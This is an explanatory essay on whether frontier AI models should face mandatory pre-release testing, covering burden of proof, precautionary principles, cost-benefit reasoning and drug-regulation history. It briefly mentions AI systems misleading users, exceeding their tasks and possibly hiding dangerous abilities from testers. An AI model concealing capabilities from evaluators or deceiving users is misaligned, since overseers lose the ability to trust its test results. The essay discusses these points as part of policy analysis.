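# Mandatory testing of frontier AI models before release, and the dispute over who must prove what

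## What is being argued about: tests, mandates and the burden of proof

A testing mandate for frontier AI is a law that requires developers to test frontier models before release. These are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Laws usually identify them by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. Some mandates would require only the tests, while others would also let an authority keep a model off the market. Most of the argument about mandates is over who has to produce evidence and what should happen to a model when there isn't enough of it.

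Suppose a company has just trained a model that knows more biology than its predecessors and finds software flaws faster. The company wants to sell access next month, but nobody has shown whether the model could help a small group kill thousands of people. If developers may release any model that no one has shown to be dangerous, the company can release it. If developers must first show that the risk is acceptable, the company has to hold the same model back until it does.

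In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not reach the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It then released the public version with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Anthropic itself had written the thresholds and decided how much uncertainty to accept.

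### What the tests cover and who runs them

Pre-deployment testing covers what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Capability tests measure the most that a determined user could get out of the model, so testers often use a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reports that its model GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. This capability put Astra at "Critical", a level in OpenAI's own safety policy that none of its earlier models had reached.

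Behaviour tests check what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm, for instance whether it stays within its task or misleads its user. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model. In safeguard tests, people and automated systems attack the refusals and filters meant to stop malicious users from misusing a capable model. A successful attack is called a jailbreak.

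The results can differ. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections even though the model had crossed the Critical line. Calling a model dangerous can therefore mean that it has a dangerous capability, or that people who would misuse that capability can access it, and anyone drafting a law has to specify which.

Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations in-house and used outside evaluators for others, including researchers at METR, an organisation that studies the risks of frontier models. Governments also test models. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the tests of another Anthropic model, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that model's cyber abilities broadly similar to those of Claude Mythos 5 but modestly weaker. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),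 part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI, by agreement, versions with reduced safeguards or none, and NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary.

### A ladder of duties

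People who support or oppose "mandatory testing" can have very different laws in mind. The possible duties range in strictness from publishing a developer's own tests to waiting for permission to release a model.

A duty to publish lets a developer test as it likes, provided it tells the public what it does. Three American states have enacted laws close to this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes statutes in California, New York and Illinois covering transparency, safety frameworks (developers' written plans for handling severe risks) and incident reporting.

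Under a duty to test to a set standard, the developer no longer chooses the test. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists requirements that lawmakers could impose, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities and estimates of how likely and how severe the key risks are. Some developers now want requirements of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI had asked for compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment. This request goes a step beyond a common testing standard.

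That step is a test by an independent evaluator, which may be a public agency or a private body. The difference matters to people who worry about who pays the evaluator. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would instead have the government define the hazard levels and place independent examiners inside the companies, as it does with large banks and nuclear plants.

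The strictest requirement is approval, which means a company cannot release a model until an authority agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme that requires approval twice, before a company develops a model and again before it deploys it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the reason for the earlier approval. A licence for deployment alone may come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies commonly use a new model internally and try it out on a small scale first.

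The ladder is a simplification, because how strict a duty is and who judges it can vary separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to deploying no future model until its safety case has passed internal review. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. A company that keeps this commitment needs approval before each deployment, but grants that approval itself. The paper also recommends sharing safety cases with governments, which would let outsiders check the reasoning without giving them a veto.

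Many objections to "regulation" apply to only part of this range. If a government agency would be slow and would hold back many harmless products for each harmful one, that is a serious objection to requiring approval, but not to a duty to publish, which holds nothing back. If nobody yet knows which tests are worth requiring, a fixed standard is premature, but the case for publication is stronger, since it is one way to find out. The complaint that companies mark their own work is instead an argument for outside testers. Whether compliance would crush small firms depends mostly on where the compute threshold lies. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a frontier model at around a hundred million dollars in 2024, already out of reach for most firms.

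### Burden, standard and default

In law, the burden of proof determines which side must produce evidence and which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. Together they set the default, which is the outcome when neither side can prove its case. In a criminal trial, the burden is on the prosecution, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is acquittal.

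There are two candidate rules for AI. A danger-first rule places no duty or restriction on developers until someone has shown a specific danger. A safety-first rule bars developers from releasing a model until they have shown that its risk is acceptable.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the safety-first rule a numerical standard. A regulator would list categories of risk and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It borrows the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The AI limits are inexact because they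 don't specify a period of time, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year is a different demand from the same limit over a model's whole life.

Even so, the numbers help illustrate how the burden of proof affects whether a model is released. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model leads to a biological catastrophe, and *T* the highest acceptable probability, here 1 in 100,000. The safety-first rule permits release only if the developer shows that *p* is below *T*. The danger-first rule permits release unless someone shows that *p* is above *T*. Suppose the best available evidence places *p* between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The developer cannot show that *p* is below *T*, and its critics cannot show that it is above. With the same threshold and evidence, the safety-first rule therefore blocks release while the danger-first rule permits it.

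Wide ranges like that are to be expected. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad range. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and erring on the side of safety where data are scarce. A defender of the danger-first rule can agree that the estimates are this uncertain but conclude that a risk nobody can estimate is a poor reason to stop anything.

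In September, Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns. The score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models, and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive and released the model. Under a strict safety-first rule for that risk, an inconclusive test would have counted against release.

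The standard of proof can offset the effect of who bears the burden. A safety-first rule restrains developers very little if they can satisfy it by filing a short report, while a danger-first rule restrains them a great deal if any plausible suspicion is enough to show danger.

Some people would rather drop the phrase "burden of proof". They complain that telling someone "the burden of proof is on you" ends conversations, and that it hides a choice about whether to compare AI to other new technologies or to an asteroid on course for Earth. They would prefer that people state their prior, the probability they start from, and defend it. This is good advice for working out what to believe, but it doesn't settle what the law should do while people with different priors still disagree and the company waits for an answer.

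### The case for each rule

The danger-first case starts from history. Societies let inventors sell leaded gasoline, asbestos and DDT, observed the damage, and then controlled them. Some of that damage was serious, but the same permissiveness also let in many things that nobody would now give up, and a general demand for proof of safety would have stopped or delayed some of them. Supporters of this view argue that rules for buildings and consumer goods work tolerably well because they rest on decades of observed failures, and that without such observations a regulator is guessing. They also consider public unease an unreliable guide. In a survey of 20 countries, people who thought genetically modified food unsafe outnumbered those who thought it safe in almost every country, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. Supporters still accept the need for rules, but think they should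 follow evidence of particular harms.

Defenders of the safety-first rule think AI is an exception to the pattern of waiting and learning. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on the testing of language models, argues that the worst outcome is the permanent loss of humanity's future, while caution would delay safe AI by some years or decades. Tests may also miss the danger, especially if a model has reasons to hide it, so a clean result from an outside tester proves little. Developers have more money, more expertise and better access to the model than any auditor, so they can produce the missing evidence most easily. The essay compares this approach to the one used for medicines, where the company does the research and waits for approval. The argument draws on the precautionary principle, a family of principles on which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against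 serious harm.

How much caution is justified depends on the size of the possible loss. A 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to ten deaths on average. If the model would speed up medical research, delaying it by a month could plausibly lead to more deaths than that. If the risk is instead the extinction of eight billion people, the average rises to 80,000 deaths, not counting future generations. People who find the safety-first rule obvious usually have the second case in mind. It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the parameters.

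The safety-first rule has its own difficulty, because a developer with a safe model needs some way to prove it. *Shifting the burden of proof* concedes that nobody could say concretely what evidence would be enough. Wasil and colleagues propose evidence from a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training, but they judged in 2024 that research into internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. If no developer can meet the standard, the rule is a moratorium, and its supporters should defend it as one.

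### Danger in the class and danger in the model

A 2023 online debate about pausing AI development showed a confusion that recurs throughout this subject. One participant doubted that developers should have to prove anything, since people had brought most past technologies under control only after seeing the harm. He argued that putting the burden on developers because AI is dangerous assumed the conclusion. Another replied that there were two burdens. Critics had to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, which this participant said they had done, citing surveys. Each developer then had to show that its particular system was safe. The same participant argued that nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking the builders of nuclear weapons to show that the potential for accidents was low.

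The sceptic accepted this distinction and used it to argue against the pause. He said that a general halt would require developers to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe, while an agency that examined each new system would ask only about that system. He found such targeted rules easier to accept. A third participant opposed dividing the burden of proof at all, arguing that governments do not negotiate a separate treaty for each design of nuclear bomb, and that the makers of huge, opaque neural networks should have to show that the whole approach can be safe.

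The two-burden position seems the most useful of these for thinking about tests. Evidence about a class of systems, such as expert opinion or accidents with similar models, can justify a duty to test, but it does not show whether a given model is dangerous. The objection that nobody has shown a model to be dangerous is therefore weak against a duty to test, since a test is how one would find out. It is much stronger against keeping the model off the market indefinitely. Likewise, a general argument that advanced AI could end in catastrophe does not show that a particular model will cause one.

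The sceptic also complained in 2023 that the case for danger was mostly abstract. That complaint is much weaker for cyberattacks now that OpenAI has reported a Critical capability in one of its own models. The two kinds of evidence also mix in practice. Disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made Anthropic less certain, so it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

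A reader can therefore ask of any proposal who must show what, to whom and how strongly, and what happens if nobody can. Under Wasil and colleagues' scheme, the developer must show a regulator that each listed risk is below a numerical threshold, and a developer that can't do so may not proceed. A law that only requires publication makes the developer show the public how it tested, but it sets no standard for the results, and unsettled questions do not delay the release. When nobody can yet prove much either way about a new model, whether it is released depends on what the proposal says should happen in that case.

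## The precautionary principle: acting before there is proof

Governments had to decide whether to act before there was proof of harm long before frontier models existed, mostly in disputes over pollution, food and chemicals. The versions of the precautionary principle that emerged all let a government act without proof, but they differ on how much evidence it needs, how far it may go and who has to prove what. Asbestos is a common example of the harm that waiting can cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time researchers had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

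### Rio and Wingspread

Two short texts come up in almost every discussion of the principle. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not an acceptable reason for putting off cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

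The other text is the Wingspread Statement. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures should be taken even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public," should carry the burden of proof. SEHN interprets this to mean that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

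Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a company with a new and possibly dangerous model could not oppose a proposed testing law on the ground that nobody has proved the danger. It could still argue that the threat is not serious or that the law would cost too much, and Principle 15 does not settle that argument. Under the Wingspread Statement, the company would lose if the evidence were inconclusive. Principle 15 therefore weakens the case for requiring proof of danger before regulating, but it does not require developers to prove safety before release. Anyone who cites the precautionary principle to support approval before release needs something like the Wingspread Statement.

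Even Wingspread does not specify the standard of proof. Critics have objected that no one can prove an activity safe with absolute certainty, so a reversed burden would stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common misconception, since the proponent would have to prove safety only up to some threshold. It also reports the practical argument that reversing the burden would give a product's maker a reason to investigate, whereas a maker whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise has a reason not to look for problems. Under a compromise, those who want a rule would offer some evidence of serious harm, and the proponent would supply information about its product.

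### Sunstein's objection

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes what is probably the best-known case against the principle. It criticizes a strong version, under which the government must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A risk needs only a minimum of scientific plausibility to count. Sunstein argues that this version leads to no decision at all, rather than to bad decisions, because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle therefore forbids both.

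If a company releases a frontier model that finds software flaws, attackers may use it, but if the company holds it back, defenders lose a tool for finding the same flaws first. A law that delays such models may also delay medical research, and some patients may die in the meantime. All these risks are plausible, so the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids releasing the model, holding it back, and passing the law.

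Yet many people feel that the principle does tell them what to do. Sunstein argues that they feel this way because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might take from them and overlook the benefits they would miss without it. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind and tend to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is. Countries are selective in this way too. Sunstein cites research that found Europe more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease.

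This objection does not apply to the Rio text. Sunstein called weak versions of the principle like this one sensible, even truisms, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm before accepting any rule. In his view, the response must still match the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a requirement that companies disclose a risk, and still stronger evidence controls. For AI, this would mean that lawmakers need less evidence to require companies to publish test results than to create a power to block a release.

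Sunstein also borrowed a list from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, that includes versions of the principle between the extremes. The mildest version is only that uncertainty should not prevent regulation. A stricter one adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. Another requires the best available protective technology unless the activity's proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk, and the strictest bans the activity unless the proponent shows the same. A company that could not prove its model safe could still release it under the technology rule if it used the best safeguards available, but not under the ban.

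### Replies to the objection

One way to defend the principle is to specify when caution should take priority. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

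Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

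Three of Gardiner's conditions fit the biological risk from frontier models fairly well. Estimates of the probability span orders of magnitude, an engineered epidemic would be unacceptable, and developers' own tests have made the threat more credible than it was a few years ago. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. But a month of testing gives up few of those benefits, while an indefinite ban could give up most of them, so Gardiner's version of the principle supports a testing mandate more easily than a moratorium.

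Maximin is also only one way to be cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. In every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If people treat the lake, the worst result is −17. If they leave it alone, the worst is −12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. A rival rule, minimax regret, minimises how much worse a choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Treatment could turn out 5 points worse and doing nothing 7, so this rule favours treatment. Both rules have defenders who regard them as precautionary, so saying that society should "be careful" with AI does not settle which kind of mistake to avoid.

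Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein more directly. He says a usable precautionary principle has to specify how bad a harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed and what precaution follows, and that these must be in proportion. In particular, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it, and the government should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

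A rule that required action on any conceivable harm would fail Steel's test, because the precaution itself could conceivably do harm. A narrower rule might require testing whenever experiments show that a type of model can help an amateur make a weapon capable of killing thousands. To use this rule against testing, an opponent would need comparable evidence that a few weeks of testing could kill thousands. That seems unlikely for most models, though it would be easier to argue against a ten-year ban. Steel's version avoids the paralysis only because it makes supporters of a precaution specify the harm and the evidence in advance.

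Sunstein, whom opponents of AI regulation often cite, objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle but supports precautions against catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he calls for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, and gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, so no one can calculate an expected value.

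### When a bare possibility is enough

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson identified a problem that precautionary rules have to avoid. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, anyone can justify almost any measure by thinking of a catastrophe it might prevent, and an opponent can argue against the measure by thinking of a catastrophe it might cause. Manson compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The familiar reply is that a different god might punish the same belief.

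The precautionary principle can be used to argue both for and against banning a new AI model. The model might help someone design a pandemic, which is a reason for the government to ban it. But the ban might prevent the discovery of a vaccine against some other pandemic, so the same reasoning also counts against the ban. One formal version of the principle rules out any act that has a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Since almost any act has some such probability, this rule might leave no options.

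The usual answer is to consider only plausible threats. Gardiner, for example, requires that threats be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests other criteria, including whether a threat has precedents or close analogies and whether it fits with other scientific knowledge. Manson's point is therefore strong against an argument based only on what a future AI might conceivably do, but much weaker when testers have measured a dangerous ability in an existing model.

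### Acting early or waiting to learn

A government that waits for better evidence may act too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it cheaply but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

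Each side of the argument about AI can cite half of the Collingridge dilemma. Those who want to wait say that lawmakers don't know enough to write good rules, while those who want to act say that by the time lawmakers do, too much will depend on the models. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that society can easily correct if they turn out badly. For AI, this suggests releasing a model to a small group first and keeping the ability to withdraw it. Pre-deployment testing also eases the dilemma because it provides some of the missing knowledge before customers depend on the model, while the company can still change it. Lawmakers can also use a disclosure law to collect evidence for later rules, as California eventually did.

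The main rival to the precautionary principle is permissionless innovation, which the American policy analyst Adam Thierer defended in a 2014 book of that name. Under this approach, which is close to the danger-first rule, people may try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

Thierer's central argument is that when a rule prevents a useful product, nobody knows what they have lost. A harmful product leads to victims, news coverage and lawsuits, but a patient whose cure arrives five years late will not usually blame the regulator, and cannot do so if the cure is never developed. Officials who fear blame will therefore be too strict. Sunstein's point about loss aversion supports the same suspicion.

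Others have applied the argument to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) summarize several critics' views in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* before disagreeing with them. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precautionary policies will limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, which would hurt economic growth and social progress. John McGinnis says that AI's substantial benefits are certain while there is no consensus on its existential risks, and he would postpone regulation until regulators know more.

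Steel, by contrast, examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all. Where they had, the rules were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a US warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delay in responding to real threats had done serious and lasting harm more often than excessive precaution had. This is useful evidence against the idea that regulators habitually overreact, but it cannot fully answer Thierer, because a study of known cases will miss products that nobody developed.

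Thierer's argument doesn't account for the fact that successful precautions are invisible too. If testing prevents an attack, there are no victims to point to, so the test may look like a waste of money. The argument also relies on society being able to learn from its mistakes, which it can do with a bad app but perhaps not with an engineered epidemic. Both principles therefore require some estimate of the benefits and drawbacks.

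### When a mandate pays for itself

A simple formula shows what that estimate involves. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous and *d* the share of dangerous models that testing catches and stops. *H* is the harm that a dangerous model would do. On the other side, *C* is the cost of testing and the delay it causes, *f* is the share of safe models that testing wrongly holds back, and *B* is the loss each time that happens. A mandate pays for itself on average when

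*p* × *d* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

In this invented example, one model in 1,000 is dangerous, mandatory testing stops half of the dangerous ones, and a dangerous model does $100 billion of harm if released. The mandate then prevents an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 million, of harm per model. Testing and delay cost $20 million per model. Testing also wrongly holds back 2% of safe models, at a loss of $1 billion each, which adds almost another $20 million to the average cost. The total cost is about $40 million, so the mandate is worth having. But if only one model in 2,000 is dangerous, the benefit falls to $25 million while the cost hardly changes, and the mandate costs more than it saves. The break-even point is about one in 1,250. Nobody can currently estimate the danger of a new model that precisely, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to adopt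 this mandate.

Across 1,000 models, testing would stop the one dangerous model half the time and would wrongly hold back about 20 safe ones. That is about 40 false alarms for each dangerous model stopped, so most companies whose models were held back would be right to say that their models were safe. The mandate is still worthwhile in this example, because a dangerous model does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm.

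A lighter duty can be justified with less evidence, which follows Sunstein's idea of matching the response to the evidence. Suppose that a duty to publish test results costs $2 million per model and does not itself hold back any models, but that the publicity leads companies to stop one dangerous model in ten. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the duty yields $10 million in benefits per model, for a net gain of $8 million, slightly less than the stricter mandate's $10 million. If one in 2,000 is dangerous, the publication duty still has a net gain of $3 million, while the stricter mandate loses about $15 million.

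The formula does not account for who bears the losses. The developer bears the testing costs and much of the loss from a false alarm, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. A company acting in its own interest may therefore test less than it should under the formula, which is a reason to make testing compulsory. The estimate of harm should also include only the harm that the model adds. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, stopping this one may prevent very little harm.

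The result depends heavily on whether the company can reverse the release. If the model runs on the company's servers, and the company could withdraw it in time to prevent nine tenths of the damage, the harm falls to $10 billion and the mandate prevents only $5 million of harm per model, far below its cost. With an open-weight model, the harm stays at $100 billion. This is a good reason for a law to treat the two kinds of release differently, although hosting does not make every harm reversible, since withdrawing a model would not remove a virus that someone had already made with its help.

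Irreversible decisions also make information more valuable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, a decision-maker who may learn more later should give extra weight to keeping options open. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applied this to regulation, comparing a precaution to buying an option to prevent the harm later.

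Using the invented numbers, suppose that releasing an open-weight model brings $1 billion in benefits and $100 million in expected harm. Releasing it immediately is then worth $900 million on average, much better than never releasing it. A perfect test costing $20 million would raise that to about $980 million, because the company would release the model only if it was safe. The imperfect test from the earlier example raises it to only about $910 million. Better tests would therefore be worth up to $70 million per model, and the research behind them could be reused for the next model.

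Delaying a release to learn more about a model's risks helps only if people do learn something in the meantime, for example by running useful tests. Some information comes only from use, as when customers find faults that testers missed. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a treatment.

The formula is least helpful for the largest harms. If the possible harm is the death of everyone alive, and each life counts for $10 million, *H* is $80 quadrillion. The stricter mandate would then be worth its cost if the chance that the model was that dangerous exceeded about one in a billion. No test can distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Someone could equally claim a one-in-a-billion chance that delaying AI will leave humanity defenceless against some other catastrophe, which is Manson's problem again. For harms of that size, the decision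 has to depend mostly on how plausible the threat is.

### Has international law already moved the burden?

Some lawyers argue that states are not free to choose between these principles. Druzin and colleagues contend that precaution is a general principle of international law, covering health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment, and that states must therefore regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They also think it logical that developers should bear the burden of proof and fully understand the threat from their products before selling them.

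For this last step they draw on a 1995 dissent by Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice. New Zealand had asked the Court to examine France's underground nuclear tests in the Pacific. It wanted the Court to rule either that the tests violated its rights or that they were unlawful unless France first carried out an environmental impact assessment. The second request was in effect for a testing mandate. Weeramantry observed that France held the relevant information while New Zealand had only indirect evidence. In his view, once a danger was "within the bounds of reasonable possibility", those who called the activity safe had to prove it. If France was right that its tests were safe, an assessment would confirm this and defeat New Zealand's claim.

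The comparison with AI holds in one respect, because developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do. But the dissent has limited legal authority. The International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, a summary of the case, records that the judges turned New Zealand down by 12 votes to 3, on a narrower ground. The Court's 1974 judgment had rested on France's promise to stop atmospheric tests, and underground tests did not break that promise. Weeramantry himself said the reversed burden was well enough established for the Court to use, but he still put the burden on New Zealand and concluded that it had made a sufficient initial case.

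The Court addressed the question directly 15 years later, in a dispute over a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between it and Argentina. Argentina argued that a precautionary reading of their treaty required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. The International Court of Justice (2010) disagreed. It held that a party which asserts a fact must prove it, and that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It added that the other party should still co-operate by providing any evidence it had. This resembles a law that makes developers hand over their test results but leaves it to the government to show that a model is dangerous.

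Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation that reverses the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. Their own version would be very hard to satisfy, because it would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the possible adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. No developer of a frontier model could honestly claim that understanding today. States have occasionally accepted such a burden by treaty. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste to report scientific studies showing that it would not be hazardous. But that requirement covered a particular activity, and no equivalent treaty covers the release of AI models.

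The more secure legal argument is that precaution permits a state to act. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization has accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. A country with a testing mandate could cite such rulings if another country complained that the mandate restricts trade. The rulings do not require any country to adopt a mandate, and they place no duty of proof on developers in countries without one. To shift the burden of proof onto companies, a legislature has to write it into national law, as several did for medicines and chemicals.

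## Drugs and chemicals: two older answers

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Since 1962 a regulator has had to agree that a new medicine is safe and works before a company can sell it. For forty years the American regulator of industrial chemicals had to collect evidence about a chemical before it could make the manufacturer collect any, while the European Union has since 2007 required companies to file safety data on the chemicals they sell. Economists, auditors and courts have had decades to study the effects of these rules.

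### Two disasters and two drug laws

In 1937 an American manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, the first sulfa antimicrobial, in diethylene glycol to sell it as a liquid. The solvent was poisonous, and 105 patients died. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* recounts that the law did not require toxicity tests before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Congress had been arguing for years about replacing the 1906 drug law. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the replacement bill had stalled and that the deaths hastened its passage.

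The 1938 law required a company to file an application showing that its drug was safe. The FDA then had at most 180 days to refuse the application, and if it did not, the company could sell the drug. The company therefore bore the burden of producing evidence, but the default was release. A weak application could succeed because officials were too busy to reject it in time.

Thalidomide exposed the limits of this arrangement. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept returning the American application as incomplete, so the review period never expired. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. Some American patients still took it because the company had given it to physicians for experimental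 use, which the law barely regulated.

In 1962 Congress removed the time limit. A new drug now stayed off the market until the FDA found it safe and effective, meaning that it did what the manufacturer claimed. Companies also had to send the FDA their plans for clinical tests, and the FDA could change or stop a test at any point. Thalidomide had reached Americans through such tests. An AI law that applied only from the day of public release would leave a similar gap for internal use and early trials.

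The 1962 rules might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, notes that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the birth defects came to light. It cites drug researchers who believe that thalidomide would have reached the American market even under those rules, given the animal tests of the time. Kelsey's delay helped because it gave the evidence from Europe time to arrive. Waiting can reveal harms that tests miss, but only if those harms appear elsewhere in the meantime. For AI, that would require someone else to release a similar model first.

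Changing the default also changed the effect of an official's inaction. Before 1962, a drug went on sale if an unsure reviewer did nothing, whereas afterwards it stayed off the market, so a staff shortage could hold up a company as much as real doubts about its drug. Companies had a stronger reason to produce whatever evidence the FDA wanted, but the FDA had less reason to hurry than before the amendments, when reviews took about seven months on average. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for its reviews. These dates restored some of the pressure of the old deadline, but a drug was not approved automatically if the FDA missed one.

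### What approval cost

Peltzman made the best-known estimate of how much the amendments reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula not previously sold. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the effect of the law from changes in the market, he used data from 1948–62 to fit a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to them.

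Losing 25 new drugs a year would matter little if they were useless, so Peltzman checked whether the drugs introduced after the amendments were better than those introduced before. He counted the drugs that the American Medical Association's evaluations described as possibly ineffective, or as no better than a cheaper alternative. The share fell from 20% in 1960–62 (16 of 80 drugs) to about 10% in 1964–70 (9 of 94), but with so few drugs he could not rule out chance. Other evidence showed no improvement. Illinois kept a list of drugs it would readily pay for on behalf of poor patients, which included 31% of the drugs from before the amendments and 27% of those from after them.

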